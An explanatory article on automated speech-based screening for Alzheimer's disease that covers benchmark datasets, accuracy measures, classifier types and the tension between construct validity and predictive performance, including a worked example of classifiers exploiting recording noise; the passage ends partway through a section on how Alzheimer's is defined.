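# Construct validity and predictive validity in automated Alzheimer's screening from speech

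## How does a computer screen for Alzheimer's disease from speech?

Automated speech screening for Alzheimer's disease uses software to estimate, from a recording of someone talking, whether that person has a cognitive impairment. The best systems now separate patients from healthy people on a standard test set with more than 95% accuracy, but few have reached a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence, speech and language processing approaches to monitoring Alzheimer's Disease* (de la Fuente Garcia, Ritchie and Luz, 2020) reviewed 51 studies from 2000 to 2019 and found promising results in nearly all of them, but very little use in clinical research or practice. A system can also reproduce doctors' labels without detecting impaired memory or language, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that it measures either.

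### The disease and the screening test

Dementia is a loss of memory, language, reasoning and other mental abilities severe enough that a person loses some independence. Several diseases cause it. The most common is Alzheimer's disease, a slow degeneration of the brain. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) attributes 60–70% of dementia cases to it. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in mental abilities that does not yet amount to dementia. Each year, 3–15% of people with MCI develop Alzheimer's disease, according to *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*.

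To diagnose the disease, clinicians combine a medical history with long cognitive tests, brain scans and sometimes an analysis of spinal fluid. Screening comes earlier. It is a cheap, quick check on many people to find those who should have the full examination. A fair number of errors is acceptable as long as somebody follows up the positives. Screening is needed because many cases are missed. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* reports that about 39.5% of dementia cases in older adults go undiagnosed, and that only 8% of older Americans with MCI have a formal diagnosis.

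Clinicians already do much of this screening with two short tests. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) gives up to 30 points for simple questions on orientation, memory, attention and language. It is easy to score but poor at detecting early dementia. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), also scored out of 30, has harder tasks and was designed to detect MCI. Both tests need a trained person to give them, in person or by telephone, whereas a telephone can record speech without one.

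Speech can plausibly show signs of Alzheimer's disease because talking draws on many abilities at once. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides speaking into conceptualisation (having something to say), formulation (choosing words and putting them in order) and articulation (moving the muscles). In the early and middle stages, Alzheimer's disease mainly disturbs formulation, so people struggle to find words and use less specific ones. Later it also affects conceptualisation, and speech can become less coherent. *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists early signs that fit this account: more pauses and hesitations, repetitions, a smaller range of words, vague expressions and misused pronouns. None of these signs is unique to Alzheimer's disease. *Integrating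 acoustic, prosodic, and phonological features for automatic Alzheimer's detection* notes that ordinary ageing also makes speech slower, less fluent and flatter in intonation, so a comparison between old patients and younger controls could mistake the effects of age for those of the disease.

### One recording, from picture to label

Most research recordings begin with the Cookie Theft task. The participant describes aloud a line drawing from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a test for language disorders. In the drawing, a boy steals cookies from a jar while a woman dries dishes beside an overflowing sink. Because everybody describes the same scene, speakers are easier to compare than in free conversation.

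*LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a speaker's hesitations to the transcript. In its example, a participant says "The boy is stealing cookies", drawing out the word "boy" and then falling silent for 1.4 seconds. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the sound into text but leaves out the hesitation, so the transcript is the same as a fluent speaker's. The system calculates the silences from the start and end time of each word. It inserts one pause marker for a gap of half a second to a second, two for a gap of up to two seconds and three for anything longer, so the 1.4-second silence gets two. It also compares the duration of each word with a reference for its number of syllables, which is 260 milliseconds for one syllable, and adds markers for the excess. "Boy" gets two of these because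 it ran between 500 and 800 milliseconds over the reference.

The transcript may also be wrong. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) lists swapped words, omissions and invented words among the errors that can distort the language signs of dementia. Findings differ on how much these errors harm detection. Cui and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy dropped markedly when automatic transcripts replaced human ones. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, found that automatic transcripts carried more diagnostic information than human ones in a collection of early-onset patients. Perhaps the recogniser makes more mistakes on impaired speech, and those mistakes help identify dementia. That would improve the score, but it would be odd to treat a recogniser's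 mistakes as a measurement of memory.

Next, the system converts the recording and transcript into features, which are numbers such as the average pause length or the count of different words. A classifier, a formula with adjustable weights, combines the features into a score between 0 and 1. A cut-off, often 0.5, turns the score into a label, either patient or healthy control. Researchers set the weights using people whose diagnosis they know (the training set) and test the classifier on other people (the test set), because it could do well on its training data by memorising the answers.

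### The Pitt Corpus and its offshoots

Nearly all the English-language results are based on one archive, the Pitt Corpus, which is part of the DementiaBank collection. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Suresh Chandra and colleagues (2026) count 552 recordings of the Cookie Theft task in the corpus, 309 from people with Alzheimer's disease and 243 from healthy controls. The recordings last 70 seconds on average. They have audible background noise, and other features also make the corpus awkward to use as a benchmark. Some participants came back for several visits, and if one visit is in the training set and another in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the voice. The groups also differ in age, with 50 of the patients' recordings and 5 of the controls' coming from people aged 80 or over.

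Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, drew a dataset called ADReSS from the Pitt corpus for a public competition. It contains recordings of 156 people, half of them patients, and the two halves match exactly in gender and five-year age band. The organisers removed steady background noise and evened out the volume to offset differences in recording conditions, such as microphone placement. They also supplied human-made transcripts and set aside 48 people as the test set.

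A year later the same team released ADReSSo, described in *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021). It has 237 people, 122 patients and 115 controls, and 71 of the 237 are in the test set. It comes without transcripts, so competitors had to work from the audio. The team balanced the groups by propensity score, the estimated probability of being a patient given one's age and gender. The groups are less closely balanced than in ADReSS, with 34 patients but only 9 controls between the ages of 75 and 80 in Sun and colleagues' breakdown. Sun and colleagues add that the organisers never published the noise-removal method for either dataset, so nobody can process a new recording the same way.

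Both datasets consist mostly of clear cases. In the ADReSS training set, the patients average 17.0 points on the MMSE and the controls 29.1. Telling these groups apart is easier than identifying people in early decline, whom a screening programme most needs to find.

### Reading the scores

One real result is enough to define the usual measures. Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, adapted LLaMA 8B, an open language model from Meta, to the ADReSSo recordings and got these outcomes on the 71 test participants:

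| | Flagged as impaired | Passed as normal |
|---|---|---|
| 35 patients | 28 | 7 |
| 36 healthy controls | 6 | 30 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients whom the test flags: 28 of 35, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy people whom it passes: 30 of 36, or 83%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of healthy people whom it flags: 6 of 36, or 17%. It is always 100% minus the specificity.
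- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 82%. Plain accuracy, 58 right out of 71, is the same after rounding because the groups are nearly equal in size. On the full Pitt Corpus, a program that called every recording a patient's would have 56% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.
- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy control. It needs the scores themselves, so the table does not yield it; Taherinezhad and colleagues report 0.90. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

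Some papers give only F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who really are patients. For this model it is 0.81.

The same error rates produce a larger share of false flags outside the laboratory, where most people don't have the disease. Taherinezhad and colleagues put Alzheimer's disease and related dementias at 11% of older adults in the United States. Among 1,000 such adults, a test with 80% sensitivity and a 17% false positive rate would correctly flag 88 people and wrongly flag about 148. More than 60% of the flags would be false, compared with about 18% (6 of 34) on the benchmark.

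### Three kinds of model

In the oldest approach, researchers choose features by hand and pass them to a simple classifier. For the 2020 competition, Luz and colleagues computed sets of 13 to 6,912 acoustic features for each stretch of speech, covering pitch, loudness, voice quality and pauses, and another 34 language features from the transcripts. With linear discriminant analysis, which in effect draws a straight boundary between the groups, the acoustic features gave 62.5% accuracy and the language features 75%. On ADReSSo, a combination of the two reached 78.87% with only audio recordings as input. Newer systems have surpassed these figures, but some still include hand-designed features, partly because a clinician can understand them.

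Pretrained models replace the chosen measurements with learned ones. A network first trains on a large amount of ordinary speech or text unrelated to dementia, and learns to turn any recording or passage into a long list of numbers. A small classifier can then learn from these numbers using only the modest number of patient recordings available. *Robust Rank Aggregation for Multimodal Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Jin and Matsui, 2026) presents a system of this type, which has the current best result on both benchmarks. HuBERT, a speech model, encodes the sound, and RoBERTa, a text model, encodes the transcript. Several logistic regressions score each encoding. A 0.7 from one may mean less confidence than a 0.7 from another, so the system converts each score into a rank among the training participants and averages the ranks. A separate classifier, which uses up to 12 hand-designed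 features, overrules the average only when it disagrees with high confidence. The words contributed somewhat more to accuracy than the sound did. Removing the text model lowered accuracy on ADReSSo by 7.0 points, and removing the speech model lowered it by 5.6.

Large language models can screen for Alzheimer's without being trained on patient recordings. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model only an instruction and a transcript or recording; few-shot prompting adds some labelled examples. Neither method changes the model's weights, as *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* (2025) explains. Sun and colleagues told the model to act as a speech-language pathologist, listed signs such as word-finding difficulty and empty speech, and asked for a one-word answer, "Dementia" or "Control". Most of the five audio models they tried did badly. One labelled nearly every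 recording "Control", and another labelled nearly every one "Dementia". Written transcripts and well-chosen examples help. Taherinezhad and colleagues got an F1 of 0.81 from GPT-4o by showing it examples from typical speakers in each group, which equals the score of their adapted LLaMA 8B.

Once researchers adjust a language model on patient recordings (fine-tuning), it behaves more like the pretrained systems and scores close to them. The table gives recent results on Pitt recordings, including those for *ADReasoner* (2026), a model that generates written reasons for its predictions.

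| Source | Model | Test data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Matsui | HuBERT and RoBERTa with hand-designed features | ADReSS | 95.8% | – |
| Jin and Matsui | the same | ADReSSo | 90.1% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | pretrained text and speech models (BERT, Whisper) | ADReSS | 87.5% | 0.94 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, adapted | ADReSS | 89.5% | 0.94 |
| Cui and colleagues | Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned | ADReSS and ADReSSo merged | 89.3% | 0.92 |
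| *ADReasoner* | audio language model trained to give reasons | Pitt | 81.1% | – |
| Cui and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, few-shot | ADReSS and ADReSSo merged | 63.7% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, zero-shot | ADReSS | 52.1% | 0.48 |

The gap between prompting and training is large enough to take seriously, but the differences among the top systems are not. Jin and Matsui's system classified 46 of 48 people correctly (95.8%), and a 2022 system in their comparison classified 45 correctly. A 95% confidence interval around 46 out of 48 runs from about 86% to 99%. Research groups have also been tuning their methods against these same test participants since 2020. Ng and colleagues compared 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease and found that reported accuracy tends to fall as datasets grow, even though more data should improve a model. They suspect that information from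 the test sets leaks into development, sometimes through repeated use, and that high scores are more likely to be published.

Performance drops further when the task includes MCI. Cui and colleagues recorded 166 people in Beijing and had their model choose between normal cognition, MCI and dementia. Its accuracy was 51 to 64%, depending on the speaking task. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) pooled the published studies on the simpler choice between MCI and normal cognition, and found a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 77% and an AUC of 0.78. It reports no variation between studies beyond chance, which is hard to believe because individual AUCs range from 0.65 to 0.91. Its standard errors depend only on group sizes and are probably too coarse for the analysis to detect the differences, so the pooled figures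 are best read as a rough midpoint.

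## What are construct validity and predictive validity, and why might one be traded for the other?

Accuracy, sensitivity and AUC compare a system's output with a clinician's diagnosis. Psychologists call this agreement criterion validity, because the diagnosis is the criterion, or outside standard. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of some attribute, called the construct. For a speech test, the construct is impairment of memory, language or other mental abilities due to Alzheimer's disease. Some researchers argue that machine learning in this field improves agreement with diagnoses but makes the systems worse at measuring impairment.

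### From a correlation to a meaning

The distinction goes back to a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), developed the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In an ordinary criterion study, they write, the investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of whatever the test should predict, and computes the correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the independent measure comes some time later, and concurrent validity if it comes at about the same time, as with a psychiatric diagnosis.

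Construct validity becomes an issue when no available criterion fully defines the attribute being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation as a fact about sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to question, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The pattern as a whole fits anxiety and counts against ambition, which no single correlation could have settled.

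Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of expected relations a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs with each other and with observable things. For a speech test of Alzheimer's disease, the network would include the predictions that patients' scores worsen as their memory does, that their scores decline over years of follow-up, that scores correlate more with a word-finding test than with years of schooling, and that scores stay the same when the microphone changes. A benchmark result tests one prediction in the network, that patients and healthy people score differently.

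Very close agreement with group labels can count against a test. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing churchgoers with people who stay away. They needed to find a difference, but the two sets of scores should also overlap, because some churchgoers are lukewarm and some absentees are devout. For the same reason, Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. Accuracy above 95% on a speech benchmark deserves some of this distrust, but not all of it, because the ADReSS patients score so far below the controls on the MMSE that a good measure of impairment would separate most of them. Impairment would be much less likely to explain the same accuracy on people with MCI, many of whom perform nearly as well as healthy people.

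A measure need not resemble what it measures. At first, the only reason to trust a mercury thermometer was that the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Then thermometers proved more consistent than touch, melting points came out nearly constant, and the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. Cronbach and Meehl use this history to show that a test can become more valid than the criterion that first justified it. Similarly, speech recognition errors could in principle be a valid sign of impaired speech. But a recogniser also makes mistakes on unfamiliar accents and poor recordings, and until researchers separate these causes, an error count lacks the kind of support that the thermometer eventually had.

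### Contamination, gaps and causes

Forty years later, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) made criterion evidence a part of construct validity. In this account, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions that follow from it, rather than being a fixed property of the test. Agreement with a diagnosis is one piece of evidence for an interpretation. Whether the interpretation holds for other groups and settings is a question for continuing research.

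Messick describes two threats to the interpretation of test scores. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The Cookie Theft task probably has this fault as a test for Alzheimer's disease, since the drawing stays in view and the speaker has little to remember. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct makes people's scores differ. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam requires so much reading that poor readers fail despite knowing the history. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. In speech screening, the test is too hard for a healthy person whose accent lowers the score, and too easy for a patient who passes as healthy because of a good microphone. Messick says that both threats are present in every assessment,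 so the practical question is how large they are.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. This definition is about causes, whereas the older theory is largely about correlations and which interpretations of a score can be justified. For a speech test, we can ask whether the score would change if a speaker's memory and language got worse and nothing else changed, and whether it would change if the speaker stayed the same but moved to another room. We can't answer either question from a correlation between scores and diagnoses, because patients and controls may differ in where they were recorded as well as in their memory and language.

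The causal definition is less useful in practice because it sets no minimum. A score meets both conditions even if impairment accounts for only a fifth of its variation and background noise for the rest. Cronbach and Meehl offer more helpful advice, which is to estimate how far a test measures its construct instead of concluding that it "is valid". For speech tests, the best approach combines the two ideas by estimating how much of the variation in scores is caused by impairment.

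### The MMPI precedent

Psychologists had a similar dispute over personality questionnaires. Strauss and Smith (2009), in *Construct Validity*, trace it to the Woodworth Personal Data Sheet of 1919, which the US Army wanted for identifying recruits vulnerable to shell shock. Woodworth took its 116 questions from case histories of neurotic patients and removed those that at least half of a normal group answered in the supposedly abnormal direction. The questions looked relevant, with one asking about memory loss and another about unease when crossing a wide street. But the questionnaire failed to distinguish college students from "avowed psychoneurotics", and its scores didn't correlate with teachers' ratings of emotional stability.

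The developers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) chose its statements by a statistical rule rather than by judging their content. They gave a large pool of statements to psychiatric patients and to people they considered normal. For each clinical scale, they kept the statements that the two groups answered differently. This method, called criterion keying, didn't require anyone to explain why the answers differed. It suited the thinking of the time. The psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote in 1950 that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation".

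The method succeeded by practical standards. Strauss and Smith count thousands of studies that support the MMPI's clinical value, and the revised version distinguishes psychiatric inpatients from outpatients. They also suggest that the emphasis on prediction may have contributed to the well-known finding that statistical formulas combine test results better than clinicians do. This record is a reason not to dismiss speech classifiers merely because their developers chose features by correlation.

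Some MMPI scales also acquired a meaning, but through later research. The Psychopathic Deviate scale was built from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Cronbach and Meehl list other groups that score high on it: Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot somebody, professional actors, pupils who later dropped out of high school, and nurses described by their supervisors as not shy. Pupils whose classmates considered them least responsible scored more than a standard deviation above those considered most responsible. No simple criterion covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet clinicians who knew the test could predict all these results, which indicates that they had a rough theory of the trait and that the scores fit it. The original separation of patients from normal people could not have provided that evidence.

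The psychologist Jane Loevinger (1957) rejected the idea that prediction could be a separate and sufficient kind of validity. Strauss and Smith summarise her view as being that construct validity includes both a test's content and its ability to predict, and so is the whole of validity. Messick traces two more specific requirements to her. People's answers should reflect the processes that the theory of the construct describes, and the scoring rule should combine the answers in a way that matches how the behaviours are related in life. Criterion keying guarantees neither, because a statement can be included in a scale for any reason that happened to distinguish one hospital's patients from one group of visitors.

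Strauss and Smith add that a keyed test is only as good as its criterion, which psychologists usually took for granted. They also argue that keying does little to build a theory that could be used to make new predictions.

A speech classifier is criterion keying on a larger scale, because it can use thousands of acoustic or learned features instead of a few hundred printed statements. Unlike answers ticked on paper, an audio recording also captures the room, the microphone and sometimes the interviewer, so a purely statistical rule can draw on far more irrelevant material.

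### The argument about Alzheimer's speech

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Profiling*, bring these ideas to Alzheimer's screening. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Clinical tests isolate particular mental abilities, so a failure on one is evidence of a particular deficit. A list-learning task, for instance, puts a load on storing and retrieving memories.
2. Pattern-recognition classifiers map a recording or transcript directly to a diagnostic label, and will use any statistical link between the two.
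3. Some of these links have nothing to do with the disease. A model can get the label right through a shortcut, and dialect or sound quality can enter the score together with real signs of impairment.
4. Such models therefore often sacrifice construct validity for predictive validity.

This is a criticism of the dominant method. Kang and colleagues don't consider the trade-off unavoidable. After testing a system that scores people's answers to clinical test questions, they conclude that the two kinds of validity are "complementary rather than competing".

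The term "predictive validity" is misleading here, and "predictive performance" is a better name for what the speech benchmarks measure. In Kang and colleagues' study, clinical assessors labelled each participant as either at risk of Alzheimer's disease or healthy, and a model succeeds when it reproduces those labels. The study did not track who later developed dementia. The same is true of ADReSS and ADReSSo. Cronbach and Meehl call this concurrent validity. The difference matters for patients, because a forecast is more useful to them than confirmation of a diagnosis they already have. Kwak (2025), in *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment*, notes that long neuropsychological tests can predict dementia years ahead, and that they are better than a brief test like the MMSE at identifying which people with MCI will decline.

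The argument is somewhat too favourable to clinical tests. Kwak points out that the total scores of the MMSE and the MoCA combine quite different tasks, so a low total is difficult to trace to a specific deficit. Even single tasks are ambiguous. Researchers have classified verbal fluency tests, in which people name as many animals as they can, under executive function, processing speed, language and semantic memory. Schimmack argues more broadly in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, because few researchers ever carried out the 1955 programme. Clinical tests can therefore have doubtful construct validity too. Still, a clinician marks the recall of a word list only by the words, so the hiss on a recording can't change the mark unless it makes a word inaudible.

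Machine learning research in general gives good support to the claim that classifiers use any available link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the standard example of a model that has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so the model can succeed by looking at the background. Its training data consist of pictures and labels, which don't specify that it should judge by the bird. According to the survey, a model tends to rely on the shortcut when it is easier to learn or when the relevant features are noisier. The second condition probably describes Alzheimer's speech quite well, because healthy people also pause, repeat themselves and forget words, whereas a difference between two microphones may be present in every second of a recording.

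A model that can use a shortcut trades construct validity for predictive validity only if the shortcut raises its score on the test set, so the points above do not yet establish a trade. The size of any trade depends on the numbers involved, as a small example shows.

### Two cues and a new clinic

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each speaker. The first, c, is a real signal of impairment, such as a measure of word-finding difficulty. The second, z, is a recording cue, such as the level of background hiss. Within the patient group and within the healthy control group, c and z are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Patients average 1 point higher than controls on c. They also average 2 points higher on z, because the researchers recorded most patients in a noisier room.

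If the two groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For c alone, d is 1, so the AUC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

When cues are independent and have equal variance, the best linear score weights each cue by how much the groups differ on it, so the classifier will learn the score c + 2z. On this score the groups differ by 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 points. The variance within each group is 1² + 2² = 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24 and d is 5/2.24 = 2.24. The AUC is Φ(1.58), or 0.94.

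Now the developers take the classifier to a clinic that records everyone in the same room. The groups no longer differ on z, so they differ by only 1 point on the combined score, whose standard deviation is still 2.24. The AUC falls to Φ(0.32), or 0.62. At a clinic where the controls have the noisier recordings, and the difference on z is −1, the patients average 1 − 2 = −1 points relative to the controls. The AUC is then 0.38, worse than guessing. The AUC of c alone stays at 0.76 throughout.

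The weight on z can differ from 2. The table shows what happens as the weight increases from zero, including the share of within-group variation in the score that comes from c.

| Score | Share of variation from c | AUC, original site | AUC, z unrelated to diagnosis | AUC, z reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 100% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| c + 0.5z | 80% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| c + z | 50% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
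| c + 2z | 20% | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

On data from the original site, there is a trade, because each step down the table improves the benchmark result but makes the score a worse measure of impairment. The trade also gets steadily worse. The first half-point of weight raises the AUC by 0.14 at the original site and lowers it by 0.02 at the clinic with one room. Going from 0.5 to 2 raises the AUC by less than 0.05 at the original site and lowers it by 0.11 at the clinic. An algorithm that maximises performance on the original data will still choose a weight of 2, because it uses only the original site's AUC, which rises with each step.

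The AUC understates the practical damage, because a clinic needs a fixed cut-off. If the developers set it at 2.5, halfway between the original group averages of 0 and 5, the combined score flags 87% of patients and 13% of healthy people at the original site. If a new clinic's only room is as noisy as the one where the original patients were recorded, the score still flags 87% of patients, but it also flags 75% of healthy people. If the room is as quiet as the one used for the original controls, the score still flags 13% of healthy people, but it flags only 25% of patients. The AUC is 0.62 in both cases. With c alone and a cut-off of 0.5, the figures would be 69% of patients and 31% of healthy people at every site, which is mediocre but predictable.

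A researcher could detect the problem without visiting a second clinic. Cronbach and Meehl suggest a way to set limits on how much of a test is irrelevant to what it is meant to measure. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. In the example, the combined score correlates 0.89 with hiss within each group, so about 80% of its variance has nothing to do with impairment. But the check works only for cues that researchers have thought to measure, and in real recordings the cues may be hard to separate. For example, impaired speakers may talk more quietly, and a recorder may amplify the hiss when it compensates for the lower volume.

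### Does a screening test need to do more than predict?

One reply to the argument is that measurement doesn't matter. Cronbach and Meehl themselves mention an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. A screening programme seems similar, since a specialist examines the people it flags and can do the measuring. On this view, if hiss identifies the patients, there is no reason to object to using it.

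Messick concedes part of this. When a test's only aim is to predict a criterion that requires reading as well as subject knowledge, the test's reading demands are a valid part of it. But this concession doesn't extend to microphones. Reading helps to predict the criterion because the criterion involves reading. A diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease doesn't involve a microphone, and the two are correlated only because of how somebody collected the data.

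*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that a dataset's sampling creates. The correlation between hiss and dementia comes from the sampling, but the one between age and dementia exists in the world, since dementia is more common among older people in almost any clinic. A program that only has to predict dementia would be right to use age. But its score would be awkward to interpret, because a doctor already knows the patient's age and wants to learn what the speech adds. A healthy 85-year-old would also start with a worse score than an impaired 65-year-old. Clinical tests often handle this by comparing people with others of the same age and education. ADReSS matches its groups by age, so a program can't use age to tell them apart.

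The more serious problem with the reply is that a test is always used to predict in settings other than the one where it was checked. Cronbach and Meehl argued that practical users need constructs for this reason. A counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has computed the test's correlation, and can do so only with some knowledge of what the test measures. A screening service constantly faces new telephones, rooms and populations. For each, it can either collect fresh diagnoses and check the test again, or rely on evidence that the score tracks impairment and will therefore still predict diagnoses there.

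The reply is right in a limited case. Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and an inference can be limited in scope. A memory clinic that tests a classifier on its own patients, with its own equipment, may reasonably use it to decide whom to examine first, even if nobody can say what the score measures. That testing no longer justifies this use once the clinic buys new microphones. It also doesn't justify telling a patient that the recording shows a decline in memory, since that is a claim about the construct. Average accuracy can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Messick accepts that a valid test may have unwelcome consequences for some people, but not consequences caused by a flaw in the test, such as a healthy person having to undergo a dementia examination because of their dialect.

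### Is the trade-off only a product of bad test data?

The other reply is that measurement must be valid, but that this doesn't require giving up predictive performance. In the table, extra weight on z improves prediction only at the original site. At both new clinics, c alone gives the best prediction and the best measurement. So the apparent trade-off depends on test data that share the training data's flaw, and it would disappear with a better test set. On this view, researchers who report a high score from a contaminated benchmark haven't gained any predictive performance by sacrificing construct validity, and they can't see this from the benchmark.

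The arithmetic supports this reply, and so do Kang and colleagues when they call the two aims complementary. The reply also corrects how people often put the argument, since a shortcut improves performance on a particular test set, which may have little to do with performance in a clinic. But the original complaint still describes the field accurately. Most English-language systems are trained and tested on the Pitt Corpus, so their test recordings will usually share the training data's flaws, and researchers choose between models by the results they can see. Matching for age and gender removes two irrelevant cues but leaves any others.

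A new site also helps only if the link between diagnosis and recording conditions is much weaker there. In the example, the combined score predicts better than c alone as long as patients exceed controls by more than about 0.62 on z, less than a third of the original difference. If two hospitals both record patients on the ward and healthy volunteers in an office, a classifier that relies on hiss could pass a cross-corpus test, which uses separately collected data. New data won't remove the conflict for correlations that exist in the world, such as the one with age. A score that includes age will still predict better than one that doesn't, and will still be a less pure measure of impairment.

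A fall in performance also doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. Suppose the patients at a new clinic are at an earlier stage of the disease and differ from healthy people by only 0.5 on c. A score made of c alone would then have an AUC of 0.64, nearly the same as the 0.62 that the contaminated score gets when the hiss no longer helps. The two cases call for opposite remedies, but researchers can't tell them apart from the AUC. To find out which one they have, they need to change the recording conditions while keeping the speech the same, or remove the speech and check whether the model still predicts the diagnosis.

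## What does the diagnosis label stand for, and how much do the systems predict?

Speech researchers take the labels for their systems from three sources. Most use a clinician's diagnosis. Some use a score on a cognitive test, and a few use evidence of disease in the brain, chiefly deposits of the proteins amyloid beta and tau. Researchers tend to call all three "Alzheimer's" in their papers, but a person can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

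### Three targets under one name

The labels in the Pitt Corpus are clinicians' diagnoses. The recordings began in the 1980s, about twenty years before scanners could show amyloid in a living brain, so the diagnoses rest mainly on symptoms. Some of the patients probably had dementia from another cause. A classifier trained on the corpus learns to reproduce the clinicians' judgement, including any mistakes they made consistently.

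A diagnosis also requires a visit to a doctor. In *Storyteller in ADNI4*, Skirrow, Meepegama and colleagues (2024) tried a speech test on volunteers in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running American research programme. The label for the 426 online participants was whether they reported a diagnosis of MCI, Alzheimer's disease or dementia. Black participants made up 31% of the 368 people with no known diagnosis but only 9% of the 58 who reported one. This gap may reflect who volunteered, but it would also appear if impaired Black Americans were less likely to get a diagnosis, in which case the label would partly measure access to doctors.

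A test score avoids that problem but has other weaknesses. *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German* points out that cognitive tests have floor and ceiling effects: many people score near the minimum or maximum, so the test can't be used to distinguish them. People also score higher when they retake the same test.

Changing the target between training and testing makes a result hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment*, Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ADReSSo, where the label is a diagnosis. On DementiaBank recordings, the model had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 83%. They then recorded 22 residents of retirement homes describing the picture used in those recordings. None of the residents had a dementia diagnosis, so the researchers used an MMSE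 cut-off of 26 to divide them into 8 people with normal cognition and 14 with impairment. Sensitivity was similar, at 70%, but specificity fell to 52.5%.

The new label may be part of the reason, since one forgotten date can move a person across the cut-off. But the residents were also eight or nine years older than the ADReSSo participants, and eight of them spoke Spanish, which the system translated into English before analysing it. The specificity was calculated from only eight people. Lima and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 39–66%, but they calculated it by retraining the model on resampled training data, so it doesn't account for how the specificity might vary with a different eight people.

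### Is the disease in the brain or in the symptoms?

Two groups of experts published conflicting definitions of Alzheimer's disease in 2024. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease*, written by Clifford Jack and colleagues for the Alzheimer's Association, defines the disease biologically, as beginning when its characteristic changes appear in the brain. Under these criteria, an abnormal amyloid scan or an abnormal result on a sufficiently accurate spinal fluid or blood test is enough for a diagnosis, even if the person has no symptoms. Symptoms only indicate how far the disease has progressed.

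Bruno Dubois and colleagues, writing for the International Working Group in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, require symptoms as well as biology for a diagnosis. They describe most people who have amyloid but normal cognition as being at risk of the disease. They instead use the term "presymptomatic" for people who are almost certain to develop symptoms, such as carriers of some inherited mutations.

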